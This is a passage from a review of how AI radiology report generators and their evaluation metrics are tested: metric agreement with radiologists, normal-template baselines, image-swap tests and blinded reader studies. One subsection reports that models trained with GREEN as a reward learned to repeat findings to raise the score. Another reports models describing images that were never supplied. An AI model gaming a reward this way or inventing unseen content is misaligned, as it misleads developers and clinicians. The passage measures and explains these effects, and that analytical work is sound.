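Some validations contain no same-patient comparisons. Baharoon and colleagues tested CRIMSON on four subsets of ReXVal, each with one candidate report per patient, and got tau_b values between 0.61 and 0.71. These values measure only how well CRIMSON orders reports on different patients. Their test on RadPref uses two candidates for the same patient and compares the difference between a metric's scores with the difference between the radiologists' ratings. CRIMSON and RadMatch both score 0.64 on this test.

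The pooled comparison suits a hospital that wants to know which of today's drafts are likely to contain the most errors. Someone choosing between two report-writing models needs the same-patient comparison, because both models draft a report for every patient and differences in difficulty between patients cancel out. Most published validations report the pooled figure, although most people use metrics to compare models.

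### Which errors produce the agreement

A metric can track the total number of errors without tracking false findings, which matter most for faithfulness. Xu and colleagues tested how well nine metrics tracked each type of significant error in RadEvalExpert. For omissions, a CheXbert score had a tau_b of 0.50 and GREEN had 0.25. For false findings, GREEN had the highest tau_b, but it was only 0.08, which was indistinguishable from zero. Yet GREEN tracked the total number of significant errors best, and Xu and colleagues call it the most reliable single metric for doing so.

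The newer metrics do better. On the same set, Corbière and colleagues report a correlation (tau_b) with false findings of 0.41 for RadMatch and 0.36 for CRIMSON. The two correlations are level when both metrics are calculated on the same studies.

The pattern is reversed on the CT reports. RadMatch's total count has a tau_b of 0.63 with invented findings, but only 0.08 with omissions and 0.01 with severity errors. Invented findings make up more than half of the errors in these reports, so they dominate any total. RadMatch's overall figure would not help a developer who needs to detect wrong severities.

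### Error counts and ratios

Error counts and ratios such as precision can rank the same drafts in opposite orders. Suppose one draft has 4 statements, 2 of them wrong, and another has 20 statements, 4 of them wrong. The first draft ranks higher by error count, but the second ranks higher by precision because 80% of its statements are right, compared with 50% for the first. The second will usually rank higher by F1 too if both drafts cover their references equally well.

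Radiologists in the annotation studies record error counts, so the usual validation favours metrics that also count errors. Huang and colleagues showed this by turning one set of Jev's judgements into two scores. On 200 RadEvalExpert reports, the sum of the discrepancies had a tau_b of 0.320 with the radiologists' counts, while F1 had 0.111. Switching from the sum to F1 also lowered the tau_b of an ordinary text-comparison model, from 0.294 to 0.082. The gap depends on the data, however. On RadEvalX, the two Jev scores reached 0.582 and 0.561, and for significant errors F1 had the higher correlation, 0.43 compared with 0.34.

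GREEN has the same disadvantage. Its official score is a ratio, but its judge also produces an error count, and Baharoon and colleagues found that the count agreed better with radiologists in all four subsets of ReXVal. In the subset selected with CheXbert, for example, the count reached 0.71 and the official score 0.62. CRIMSON's plain error count also beat its official score in all four subsets. Part of RadMatch's lead in the first table therefore comes from the fact that it is a count, like the radiologists' assessments, while its competitors are ratios.

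A ratio is often a more natural measure of faithfulness, because faithfulness concerns how far a reader can trust what the draft states. A metric could measure this well and still score poorly in the standard test, which uses the radiologists' total error counts. Dividing those counts by the number of statements in each draft would make the test fairer.

### When an empty report wins

Schwartz and colleagues also scored a report that contained no findings and compared it with MAIRA-2's draft for each of 150 studies. The table gives the percentage of studies in which the empty report scored better, counting a tie as half.

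| Metric | Empty report scores better |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 1.0% |
| RadGraph F1 | 6.7% |
| GREEN | 10.7% |
| CheXbert F1 | 21.0% |
| RadRef | 30.7% |
| CRIMSON | 54.7% |
| BERTScore | 90.7% |

GREEN and CRIMSON have almost the same tau_b on ReXVal, yet they lead to opposite conclusions about whether MAIRA-2's drafts are usually better than nothing. Validation on ReXVal couldn't have revealed this difference, because every candidate in it is a full report that resembles the reference.

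A low percentage isn't necessarily a good sign. BLEU-4 almost never scores the empty report above a draft, because an empty text can't match anything and a draft that shares one short phrase with the reference will score higher. CRIMSON's 54.7% may be partly justified, because CRIMSON scores an empty report like a normal template, which scores higher than any draft whose false findings outweigh its correct ones. BERTScore's 90.7% is much harder to justify and may be an artefact of how the program handles an empty text.

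This test shows that a score needs a known zero point before anyone can call it good or bad. It can't show which metric is right, because no radiologist judged whether the drafts were better than no draft at all.

### Repeated runs and different judges

A metric that uses a language model may score the same two texts differently from one run to the next. Huang and colleagues ran several metrics five times on the same 50 pairs of reports. With a local judge, RadMatch uses a temperature of 1 by default, and at that setting it gave identical scores in all five runs for only 10% of the pairs. At a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable next word, it did so for 82%. Its average tau_b with the radiologists also rose, from 0.40 to 0.47, so some of its apparent disagreement with them was random noise. RadFact gave identical scores for 88% of the pairs and GREEN for all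 of them.

Requiring identical scores is a strict test for a metric that reports decimals. Jev never gave the same score five times, but the tau_b between its rankings from different runs was 0.99. For RadMatch at a temperature of 1, it was 0.66.

When Corbière and colleagues used another judge, Gemma 4 31B, at a temperature of zero, RadMatch gave the same count across four runs for 99.5% of the chest X-ray pairs and 76% of the longer CT pairs. Changing the hardware or the number of simultaneous requests altered between 7% and 26% of the counts, depending on the set. CRIMSON was less stable, and its score stayed the same over five runs for only 62% of ReXVal pairs and 19% of CT pairs. The largest change for a single report was about 1.0 on a scale from −1 to 1.

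RadMatch's agreement with radiologists changes little when one strong judge replaces another. With seven judges, ranging from open models that run on local hardware to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, tau_b was between 0.75 and 0.82 on ReXVal and between 0.40 and 0.48 on the CT reports. The newest commercial model had no clear advantage over the open Qwen3.8-27B. Only a small model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, did much worse, with 0.17 on the CT reports, because its attempts to match findings often failed the program's checks.

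But judges that rank reports equally well can count different numbers of errors. On the same RadEvalExpert drafts, GPT-4.1 found an average of 2.63 significant errors and GPT-6 Astra found 2.16. A developer who scored last year's model with GPT-4.1 and this year's with GPT-6 Astra would see an 18% improvement even if the two models wrote identical reports. RadMatch scores are therefore comparable only if the same judge produced them.

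### Training a model to raise its score

A metric faces a harder test when developers use it as a training reward, because the model then learns to produce whatever raises the score. According to Corbière and colleagues, when the CheXalign project used GREEN in this way, the trained models wrote reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly by repeating themselves.

GREEN's score is the number of matches divided by matches plus significant errors, so repeating correct findings can raise it. A draft with three matches and two significant errors scores 0.60. If the model states the three correct findings twice and the judge counts six matches, the score rises to 0.75, although the report contains no new information.

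To measure this weakness, Corbière and colleagues padded the ReXVal candidates in different ways.

| Padding | Change in GREEN score | Change in RadMatch error count |
|---|---|---|
| The whole report repeated | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Five generic normal statements | −0.06 | +0.08 |
| Three hedged abnormal statements | −0.32 | +2.33 |

Repeating a finding raises the GREEN score but barely changes RadMatch's count, because RadMatch matches the repeated finding to the same finding in the reference. Both metrics correctly penalise the hedged abnormalities.

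Duplicating every report only changed GREEN's agreement with the radiologists from 0.62 to 0.63, so the standard validation can't detect this weakness. Radiologists don't repeat whole reports, so the annotated sets contain no examples of such repetition, but a model will still learn to do it during training. RadMatch resisted these three kinds of padding, but nobody has yet shown what a model would learn if developers trained it to lower RadMatch's count.

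### Ranking systems, tracking cohorts and judging one report

The evidence supports using the better metrics to rank report-writing models on a large test set, provided all the models draft reports for the same patients and the same judge scores those reports at the same settings. Random mistakes then largely cancel out. Corbière and colleagues estimate that differences above about 0.06 errors per report in RadMatch's average exceed the variation between runs. The choice of patients adds further uncertainty. Systematic biases don't cancel out, however large the test set is. If a metric scores short drafts too highly, testing on 10,000 patients will make the wrong ranking look more certain. A ranking is more trustworthy if an error count and a ratio both produce it.

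Tracking one system over time is also reasonable. A hospital could score each month's drafts against the radiologists' final reports, as long as the radiologists didn't write those reports by editing the drafts, which would make the two artificially similar. The hospital has to keep the mix of patients roughly constant or adjust for changes in it. If the intensive care unit fills up in winter, reports get longer and error counts rise even though the model hasn't changed. The judge also has to stay the same, which is easier with an open model than with a commercial one that the vendor may update. Kontogeorgis and colleagues recommend having radiologists check a smaller sample against the images to confirm that the metric still reflects what matters clinically.

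None of these results justifies accepting or rejecting a single report because of its score. CRIMSON, the best metric in Schwartz and colleagues' same-X-ray comparison, still put about a quarter of the untied pairs in the wrong order, and deciding whether one report is safe is harder than deciding which of two is worse. A radiologist's error count is also a weak guide to a single report. In Schwartz and colleagues' reader study, only about a fifth of the variation in one reader's counts reflected differences between the reports that the other reader also saw. A list of suspected errors is more useful than a score for judging a single report, because a radiologist can check each one against the image.

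## Does a good score show that the model used the image?

Most sentences in a chest X-ray report describe something normal, and the wording varies little between patients. A program can therefore match much of a reference report without receiving the X-ray. Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics*, using the IU-Xray collection, where about 76% of sentences describe no abnormality. They built one report from some of the most common normal sentences and used it for every patient. It scored 0.289 on BLEU and 0.357 on ROUGE-L, while the best of four trained models scored 0.310 and 0.380. Because most of the 14 labels are absent in most patients, its label accuracy was 0.915, close to the 0.916 of one of the trained models. But its AUROC was 0.5, the level of chance, because a report that never changes can't separate sick patients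 from healthy ones.

*Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019) similarly reports that a text generator that did not use the image had ROUGE scores not far below those of trained models. Models and metrics have since improved, but a fixed report is still surprisingly hard to beat.

### The normal template as a zero point

A normal template is a report of only normal findings that is used unchanged for every patient. Corbière and colleagues built one for each of seven datasets, using only normal reports from the training data. For MIMIC-CXR, they used the most common findings section, which appears word for word in 1,136 of 62,101 normal reports. They then used RadMatch to count the significant errors in the templates and the models' drafts.

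These errors are either misses (findings in the reference that the draft omits or contradicts) or false claims. A model leaves fewer errors than the template if

template's misses − model's misses > model's false claims − template's false claims

To beat the template, the model has to correctly report more of the findings the template misses than it adds false claims. In the running example, the template has one significant error because it rules out the small left effusion. The invented draft makes the same error and adds a false finding of cardiomegaly, so it has two errors and loses. A draft that reported the effusion but also falsely reported cardiomegaly would tie with the template. If it falsely reported pneumonia as well, it would lose, even though it had found the only significant abnormality.

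The table gives average errors per report for some of the systems.

| Test set | System | Misses | False claims | Significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXagent-2 3B | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.08 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Normal template | 2.48 | 0.05 | 2.53 |
| MIMIC-CXR | MedGemma 27B | 2.09 | 1.22 | 3.31 |
| CT-RATE | NV-Reason-CT | 1.29 | 0.38 | 1.67 |
| CT-RATE | Normal template | 1.85 | 0.26 | 2.11 |
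| Merlin-CT | Normal template | 5.34 | 0.00 | 5.34 |
| Merlin-CT | Merlin | 4.98 | 1.52 | 6.50 |

On MIMIC-CXR, CheXagent-2 includes an average of 1.03 findings per report that the template misses and adds 0.58 false claims, so it makes fewer errors overall than the template. MedGemma 27B includes an average of 0.39 such findings per report and adds 1.17 false claims. Its reports describe more of the patient's disease than the template does, but a radiologist would have more to correct in them.

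### Ten chest X-ray models and 13 CT models

Three of the ten chest X-ray models (CheXagent-2, CheXOne and MAIRA-2) beat the template on MIMIC-CXR. On IU-Xray, where most of the X-rays are normal, the template averages only 0.38 significant errors per report, and no model beats it by a statistically significant margin. Across the three chest X-ray datasets, models beat the template in 6 of 30 tests.

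The CT models did much worse. In 38 of 41 tests, they left statistically significantly more errors than the template. In the other three, NV-Reason-CT and nnFoundationViT beat the template on CT-RATE, and nnFoundationViT tied with it on Merlin-CT, a set of abdominal scans.

Part of the reason is that 27 of the 38 losses came from models tested on datasets they weren't trained for. But models also lost 11 of the 14 tests on familiar data. The two HoloCT models had even trained on 315 of the 399 scans in AMOS-MM, an abdominal test set, and both still made over one more error per report than the template.

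The result also depends on treating a miss and a false claim as equally bad. Models would beat the template in 7 of the 41 CT tests if a false claim counted half as much as a miss, and in 13 if it counted a quarter as much. In 7 other tests, the model missed at least as much as the template, so it would not beat the template even if false claims were not counted.

### Findings that hardly depend on the patient

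Corbière and colleagues also compared how often a model reports a finding when the reference mentions it and when it doesn't. If a model ignored the scan, the two rates would be about the same. The table gives both rates for two models on CT-RATE. Atelectasis is the partial collapse of a lung.

| Model | Finding | Reference mentions it | Reference omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | Atelectasis | 57% | 49% |
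| CT-CHAT | Emphysema | 65% | 58% |
| CT-CHAT | Nodules | 64% | 60% |
| NV-Reason-CT | Atelectasis | 47% | 11% |

CT-CHAT has higher recall for atelectasis than NV-Reason-CT, meaning that it reports the finding more often when the reference mentions it. But it also reports atelectasis in about half of the patients whose reference doesn't mention it, so a reader learns almost nothing about the patient from the statement. Some of those patients may have slight atelectasis that the radiologist left out, but that can't easily explain why the two models differ so much.

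The model Merlin makes false claims that an incomplete reference can't explain. Its reports include a hysterectomy (removal of the uterus) for 84% of the Merlin-CT studies, and for 86% of those whose reference describes a prostate. Surgical removals like this make up over 90% of Merlin's unsupported significant claims. Its average of 1.52 false claims per report doesn't show that nearly all are of one kind, or that the model makes them for men and women alike.

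### Could the unsupported claims be true?

As in any comparison with a reference report, some of the models' "false" claims may be real findings that the radiologist omitted. Corbière and colleagues reply that a very large share of these claims would have to not count as errors for the result to change. On AMOS-MM, NV-Reason-CT correctly reports an average of 0.17 findings per report that the template misses, but adds 0.55 false claims. To tie with the template, 0.38 of those 0.55 claims (69%) would have to not count as errors. On the chest CT dataset CTRG-Chest, the figure is 43%. These are the lowest percentages for any model on the two datasets.

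This reply is weaker than it looks, because the template also misses real findings that the radiologist omitted. Each such finding would remove an error from the model's count and add one to the template's, so about half as many would be enough, or roughly 35% on AMOS-MM and 21% on CTRG-Chest. On Merlin-CT, the best model would need only 3% of its claims to be harmless, so its result is effectively a tie. The overall pattern would probably hold, since most of the CT models are much further behind, but the order of the closest competitors might change.

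Corbière and colleagues also built the metric they used for the audit. They point out that older scores agree with it, since ROUGE-L, BERTScore, RadGraph F1, RadCliQ and GREEN all rank the template first among 12 systems on CT-RATE. This agreement is weak support for the metric, because a template made from a dataset's most common sentences is bound to do well on scores that reward common sentences. Label F1 ranks the template last, which is just as predictable, because the template never reports an abnormality.

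### One report for hundreds of patients

Some models in effect write a normal template themselves. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* and measured it on 1,564 chest CT scans from CT-RATE. Their own system, CLarGen, first uses a classifier to decide which abnormalities are present, then has a language model write them up.

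| Source of the reports | Scans that got the commonest report | Different reports needed to cover 80% of scans | ROUGE-L | Label F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.8% | 1,204 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| CT-CHAT | 28.9% | 59 | 0.382 | 0.189 |
| SAMF | 20.8% | 6 | 0.388 | 0.097 |
| CLarGen | 1.8% | 780 | 0.298 | 0.486 |

CT-CHAT gave 452 patients the same normal report, apart from trivial differences in formatting. SAMF used only six reports for four-fifths of all patients, yet it had the highest ROUGE-L of the five systems that Maye-Lasserre and colleagues compared. Rare findings are missed most often. Of the 112 patients with fluid around the heart, CT-CHAT reported it in one and SAMF in none.

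The image features don't seem to be the main problem. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features from three image encoders, and its F1 rose from 0.385 with the weakest encoder to 0.512 with the strongest. When a conventional report generator used the same encoders, its F1 stayed between 0.184 and 0.193. The strongest encoder provided more information about disease, but the generator didn't include it in its reports.

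This account of CT-CHAT is hard to reconcile with the one from the RadMatch audit, which used almost the same scans. A model that gives more than a quarter of patients an entirely normal report, and rarely mentions even common abnormalities, should not also report nodules in about 60% of patients. The two groups may have used different prompts or settings, but they agree that CT-CHAT's reports depend only weakly on the scan.

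Choosing a model's settings by score can favor settings that make it give many patients the same report. In *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on chest X-rays from ReXGradient-160K and had it write reports for 2,000 others. When it always chose the most probable next word, only 0.3% of its reports were distinct, or about six reports for 2,000 patients, and BERTScore was 0.78. When it chose words with moderate randomness, 97% of the reports were distinct, but BERTScore fell to 0.73.

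Varied reports are not necessarily better, though. A program that picked a random training report for each patient would produce plenty of variety without using the image. Counting distinct reports can expose a collapsed model, but to show that a model uses the image, researchers need to change the image and check whether the report changes.

### Taking the image away

The simplest change is to provide no image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images they hadn't attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that researchers often add in evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the missing image was medical, Gemini 3 Pro invented diseases more often than normal results. If an image failed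 to upload in a hospital, a model could therefore write a fluent report of a disease without having seen the image.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model on the questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out test questions, it outscored every multimodal model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of a question and its answer options can reveal a lot about the correct answer. A report generator gets fewer clues, but the indication, the technique and the previous report can help it predict the findings without using the image.

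Another option is to give the model a black image. In *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* (2026), RGRG, a model that writes one sentence per region of the chest, selected ten regions to describe in a black image, compared with an average of 12.8 in real X-rays. This is a single example. Models also never see black images in training, so if the score drops, the cause may be either the missing information or the unfamiliar input.

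### Giving the model another patient's image

Patel and Liu (2026), in *BrainDiff*, avoid this problem by swapping in another patient's scans, which are wrong for the report but otherwise ordinary. The measure is simple:

image contribution = score with the patient's own images − score with another patient's images

BrainDiff uses a patient's earlier and current brain MRI scans, along with the earlier report, to write a report on what has changed. Its reports are scored with a version of RadGraph F1.

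| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Earlier report and the patient's own scans | 0.384 |
| Earlier report and another patient's scans | 0.345 |
| The patient's own scans only | 0.260 |
| Another patient's scans only | 0.206 |

The right scans add only 0.039, or about 10% of the full score. Another 26% comes from the earlier report. The remaining 64% comes from the resemblance between brain MRI reports, since one patient's reference report scores 0.247 when compared with another patient's. The test probably overstates the value of the earlier report, because GPT-5.4 wrote the reference texts from the radiologists' earlier and current reports.

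Patel and Liu then compared two ways of training the model. In one, they hid the earlier report in 30% of the training steps and penalised the model if it did as well with the wrong earlier scan as with the right one. This raised the image contribution from 0.026 to 0.039 but lowered the score from 0.390 to 0.384. Someone choosing between the two versions by average score would therefore have picked the one that used the scans less.

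Text in the prompt can also reduce how much a question-answering model relies on the image. *ModaLens* (2026) describes a test in which MedGemma-27B answered 14 questions about each of 3,199 chest X-ray cases, before and after the image was replaced with another. When the prompt included a radiology report, 4.26% of the answers changed, compared with 20.94% when it didn't. Neither figure measures error, because most of the replacement images came from the same patient and the correct answer was often the same.

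### Swaps that should and should not change the answer

A random swap has the same weakness. If both patients have normal hearts, a good model should write "heart size is normal" for both, and the unchanged sentence doesn't show that it ignored the X-ray. (When Schwartz and colleagues tested their checker RadRef with swapped X-rays, choosing very dissimilar pairs widened the gap between right and wrong images.)

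*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated each yes-or-no question about a finding with two replacement X-rays, one with the same correct answer as the original and one with the opposite answer. The table shows the percentage of a system's originally correct answers that changed after each swap. An ideal reader would change 0% of them when the correct answer stayed the same and 100% when it reversed.

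| System | Changed, same correct answer | Changed, opposite correct answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier on image features | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. On a subset of 452 questions where the finding was always present, always answering yes scores 100%, and a language model that received no images scored 91.8%. Mistral Small 4 did change its answers when the image changed, but about as often when the answer should have stayed the same as when it should have changed. Swapping in a random image would have suggested that the model was using the X-ray, even though its answers were almost unrelated to the finding.

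MedGemma clearly used the image, yet it kept nearly half of its correct answers after the image was swapped for one that made them wrong. Some of the difference in the last column may also come from the type of view rather than the finding. X-rays taken from front to back often come from patients too ill to stand, so a model can guess at disease from the view. When Lotfinia and colleagues included only cases where both replacements had the same view as the original, the difference for the four systems that used the image fell from 23–42 points to 16–34 points.

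The same design would work for report generators. In the running example, a developer could replace the X-ray with one from another patient who has a small left effusion, and then with one from a patient who has none. If the model reports the effusion for the first two patients but not the third, it has at least responded to something that differs between the first two X-rays and the third.

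## How do generated reports compare with radiologists' reports when both are read against the image?

A model that uses the image still makes mistakes, but so do radiologists, and an error rate for drafts is hard to interpret without one for radiologists' reports. Blinded reader studies measure both. Researchers have a model write reports on X-rays that radiologists have already reported on. Other radiologists then look at each X-ray, read one or both reports without knowing who or what wrote them, and grade what they read. They grade the original report against the image instead of treating it as the standard. In the running example, they could credit the draft for mentioning the old rib fracture and mark down the radiologist's report for omitting it.

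This comparison works only if the readers don't know who or what wrote each report. The radiologists in CLARITY failed fewer of the original reports than of MedGemma's drafts, but they could see the original wording while they graded.

### The RADPEER scale

Many reader studies use RADPEER, a scale the American College of Radiology developed for radiologists to check each other's work. A radiologist rereads a case and gives the report a 1 for complete agreement, a 2 for an understandable miss or a 3 for an unacceptable miss. The radiologist then adds an "a" if the miss is clinically insignificant or a "b" if it is significant.

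RADPEER gives each report a single score. A reader might give the invented draft a 2b for wrongly ruling out the small effusion, or a 3b because it also falsely reports an enlarged heart. The radiologist's report might get a 2a for omitting the old fracture. The score doesn't show whether the reader objected to a false statement or an omission, so it measures disagreement with a second reader rather than faithfulness itself.

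Some studies also change the scale. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-point scale from 1 (clinically significant discrepancy) to 5 (complete agreement), so higher scores are better, the reverse of the original scale.

### Five models in an emergency department

Lim and colleagues compared five models with radiologists at Seoul National University Hospital. They chose 478 emergency patients with fever or respiratory symptoms who had a chest X-ray and a chest CT on the same day. Each model wrote a report from the X-ray alone, without clinical information or earlier scans. Three thoracic radiologists rated the five generated reports and the radiologist's report for every patient, in random order and without knowing the source of each, which gave 1,434 ratings per source.

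| Author | 3b | 2b or 3b | Acceptable with minor edits at most | Acceptable as is | Median words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 30.3% | 74.3% | 43.5% | 5 |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 20.3% | 84.5% | 58.2% | 10 |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 27.9% | 71.4% | 42.9% | 275 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 65.6% | 37.3% | 19 |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 38.4% | 63.7% | 39.7% | 46 |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 57.1% | 41.1% | 25.3% | 32 |

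AIRead, a commercial model from the Korean company Soombit.ai, beat the radiologists on all four ratings. MedGemma came close to the radiologists, and the other three models did worse. The paper declares no funding, but two authors own shares in Soombit.ai, where one is chief technical officer and the other is medical director.

The radiologists' figures probably understate what they can do. Residents wrote most of the original reports until February 2024. After that, a nationwide strike by trainee doctors left board-certified radiologists to cover the emergency department on top of their usual work. Korean reports are also very short, and a five-word report leaves out a lot. The cases were probably harder than average too, since every patient also had a CT scan. None of this explains why AIRead did so much better than the other four models on the same X-rays.

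Readers weren't told who wrote each report, but after a few patients they could easily have recognised MedGemma's by their length. The length may also have helped MedGemma's RADPEER scores, because a report that lists many possibilities is less likely to miss a finding. In one patient with a large pneumothorax, MedGemma described the compressed lung as a possible mass, infection, fluid or consolidation. Lim and colleagues think this style scores well on RADPEER but makes the reports less useful, and the readers rated MedGemma's language the least clear of the six.

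### What the CT scans confirmed

The same-day CT scans allow a separate check of individual findings. After the reader study, a thoracic radiologist reviewed each CT, and a program extracted the findings from the six reports. Lim and colleagues give the number of correct and incorrect reports for each finding, which is enough to calculate how often a reported finding was false.

| Finding | Author | Share of CT findings reported | Share of reported findings that CT did not confirm |
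|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | Radiologists | 43% | 7% |
| | AIRead | 68% | 14% |
| | MedGemma | 72% | 32% |
| Lung opacity | Radiologists | 61% | 17% |
| | AIRead | 78% | 25% |
| | MedGemma | 77% | 37% |
| Cardiomegaly | Radiologists | 21% | 30% |
| | AIRead | 87% | 58% |
| | MedGemma | 73% | 58% |

For all three findings, AIRead reported more of the abnormalities than the radiologists did, but more of what it reported was false. Its better ratings therefore seem to come from completeness. A reader who prefers a false alarm to a missed effusion would call AIRead the better reporter, but the radiologists would score higher on faithfulness alone.

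CT shows small effusions and faint opacities that nobody could see on the X-ray, so using it as the standard inflates the omission rates for both generated and radiologists' reports. This affects the last column less, because an effusion that a same-day CT doesn't show was probably not there. The cardiomegaly figures are the least certain, because a radiologist in a hurry may notice a large heart and not mention it, and the heart can look larger on an X-ray than on CT.

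For rarer findings, there are too few cases to support a ranking. Nine patients had a pneumothorax. The radiologists and AIRead each reported it in seven, MAIRA-2 in five, MedVersa in four, MedGemma in two and Lingshu in none. Neither the radiologists nor any of the models reported any of the ten cases of miliary nodules (many tiny spots spread through the lungs).

### Would a radiologist sign it unchanged?

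Hong and colleagues used a stricter test and more X-rays. They trained their model on 8.8 million pairs of X-rays and reports from 42 hospitals. Four radiologists read its reports on 2,145 test X-rays, along with reports by radiologists and by GPT-4Vision, and said whether they would endorse each one as their own without changes. They accepted 70.5% of the model's reports, 73.3% of the radiologists' and 29.6% of GPT-4Vision's. (The abstract gives 8,680 as the total number of ratings for the model, but four readers rating 2,145 reports each would give 8,580, which also fits the percentage.) The model seems to be AIRead or an earlier version of it, since Lim and colleagues cite this paper as their source for AIRead.

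The same readers ranked the model's report first in 60% of their comparisons, even though they accepted slightly fewer of its reports than of the radiologists'. This can happen if the model writes the more detailed report on most X-rays but makes unacceptable mistakes more often than radiologists do. Readers' preferences are therefore a poor guide to faithfulness.

One of the published cases, described in AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study*, resembles the running example. The model found a broken left collarbone that the radiologist's report didn't mention, and two of the three radiologists who set the reference standard confirmed the fracture. But the model also reported a pneumothorax, which none of the three saw, and referred to a CT scan it had never received.

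Acceptance rates from different studies can't be compared directly. Hong and colleagues' readers would have signed 73.3% of the radiologists' reports unchanged, while Lim and colleagues' readers found 43.5% acceptable without changes. Differences between patients, readers and local reporting styles can easily produce a gap this large, so a model that scores 70% in one hospital isn't necessarily better than one that scores 58% in another. To compare a model with radiologists, the same readers have to judge both sets of reports on the same X-rays.

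A newer study had similar results to the Korean one. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a study of several patient groups in which 88.4% of the AI reports were acceptable, about the same as for radiologists' reports. Fewer of the AI reports than of the radiologists' were usable without revision. The AI reports were more sensitive to abnormalities that needed referral but less specific, so they raised more false alarms. Most of the thoracic radiologists who answered a survey did not consider the AI reports reliable enough to replace a radiologist's.

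In the older Flamingo-CXR evaluation, the AI report was preferred or judged equivalent to the radiologist's in 77.7% of cases on one set of X-rays and 56.1% on another, according to *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026), a review of 101 studies. Clinically significant errors remained. Two reports with the same serious error would count as equivalent, so even a score of 100% wouldn't mean the AI reports were safe.

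### Invented and missed narrowings

A study from outside radiology separates false findings from omissions more clearly. In coronary angiography, a cardiologist injects dye into the heart's arteries and films them with X-rays to look for narrowings. Harrabi, Wu and colleagues built DeepCORO-CLIP, a model that reads all the films from one examination and fills in a template report (*A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, 2026). Two cardiologists who didn't know the author of each report made 365 assessments of reports on 288 examinations.

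| Readers' judgement | AI reports | Cardiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 24% | 12% |
| Contains a hallucinated finding | 17% | 14% |
| Misses a clinically important finding | 24% | 16% |
| Identifies the most important narrowing | 67% | 89% |

The AI reports were unacceptable twice as often as the cardiologists' reports, but the readers found invented findings in them only slightly more often. Harrabi and colleagues attribute nearly all of the unacceptable AI reports to a missed narrowing near the start of a main artery. So the AI reports were about as faithful to the image as the cardiologists' but much less complete.

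The results support this interpretation less firmly than the summary suggests. The differences in hallucinations and in missed findings (P = 0.088) could both be due to chance. The clearest evidence for omissions is in the last row, which covers only the assessments in which the reader answered that question. The two readers also disagreed about which reports were bad. They agreed on 84% of the 77 examinations that both assessed, but they would often have agreed by chance because most reports were usable. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

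The omissions are partly due to the choice of threshold. DeepCORO-CLIP gives each section of artery a probability of serious narrowing, and the report mentions a narrowing only if the probability is at least 0.50. For the left main artery, this threshold catches 51% of narrowings, and 68% of the reported narrowings are correct. A lower threshold catches 87%, but only 32% of the reported narrowings are then correct.

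In the test set, about 77 of every 1,000 left main arteries were narrowed. At the first threshold, the reports would mention 39 of these narrowings and about 18 false ones. At the second, they would mention 67 and about 142 false ones. Changing the threshold can therefore move the same model from fairly faithful reports that miss half the disease to fairly complete reports in which most of the narrowings are false. A hallucination rate of 17% depends on the chosen threshold as much as on the model.

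Some of the narrowings counted as invented may be real, because the labels came from the hospital's own reports. When specialists remeasured a sample of the films, they found that the original reports had mentioned only 47% of the narrowings.

### The draft and the signed report

In the comparisons so far, readers saw the generated reports exactly as the model wrote them. In a hospital, a radiologist would normally edit and sign the draft before it reaches the patient's doctor. Suppose a radiologist reviewing the invented draft notices that the heart is normal but overlooks the small effusion.

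| Draft | Signed report | True of the image? |
|---|---|---|
| No pleural effusion | No pleural effusion | No |
| No pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Yes |
| Old right rib fracture | Old right rib fracture | Yes |
| Cardiomegaly, unchanged from the prior study | Heart size is normal | Yes |

Two of the draft's four statements are true, compared with three of the four in the signed report, so the edit helped. But compared with the reference report, which a radiologist wrote without a draft, the signed report adds an old fracture and misses the effusion, the most important finding.

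The number of errors in the signed reports depends on three things:

signed errors = draft errors × (1 − share the radiologist catches) + errors the radiologist adds

Signed reports can end up with more errors even when the drafts have fewer, if radiologists come to trust the drafts and miss more of their errors. Suppose 100 drafts contain 30 errors and radiologists catch 90% of them, so three remain. If a newer model makes only 10 errors but radiologists catch 60%, four remain. Huang and colleagues warn of this effect, known as automation bias, in their review, and note that it is a particular risk when checking is complicated.

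*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognised notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be the hardest errors to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. They are likely to be even harder to spot in radiology, because a radiologist checking a draft for omissions has to search the whole image again, while a doctor checking a consultation note can remember the consultation.

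### Do radiologists write better reports with a draft?

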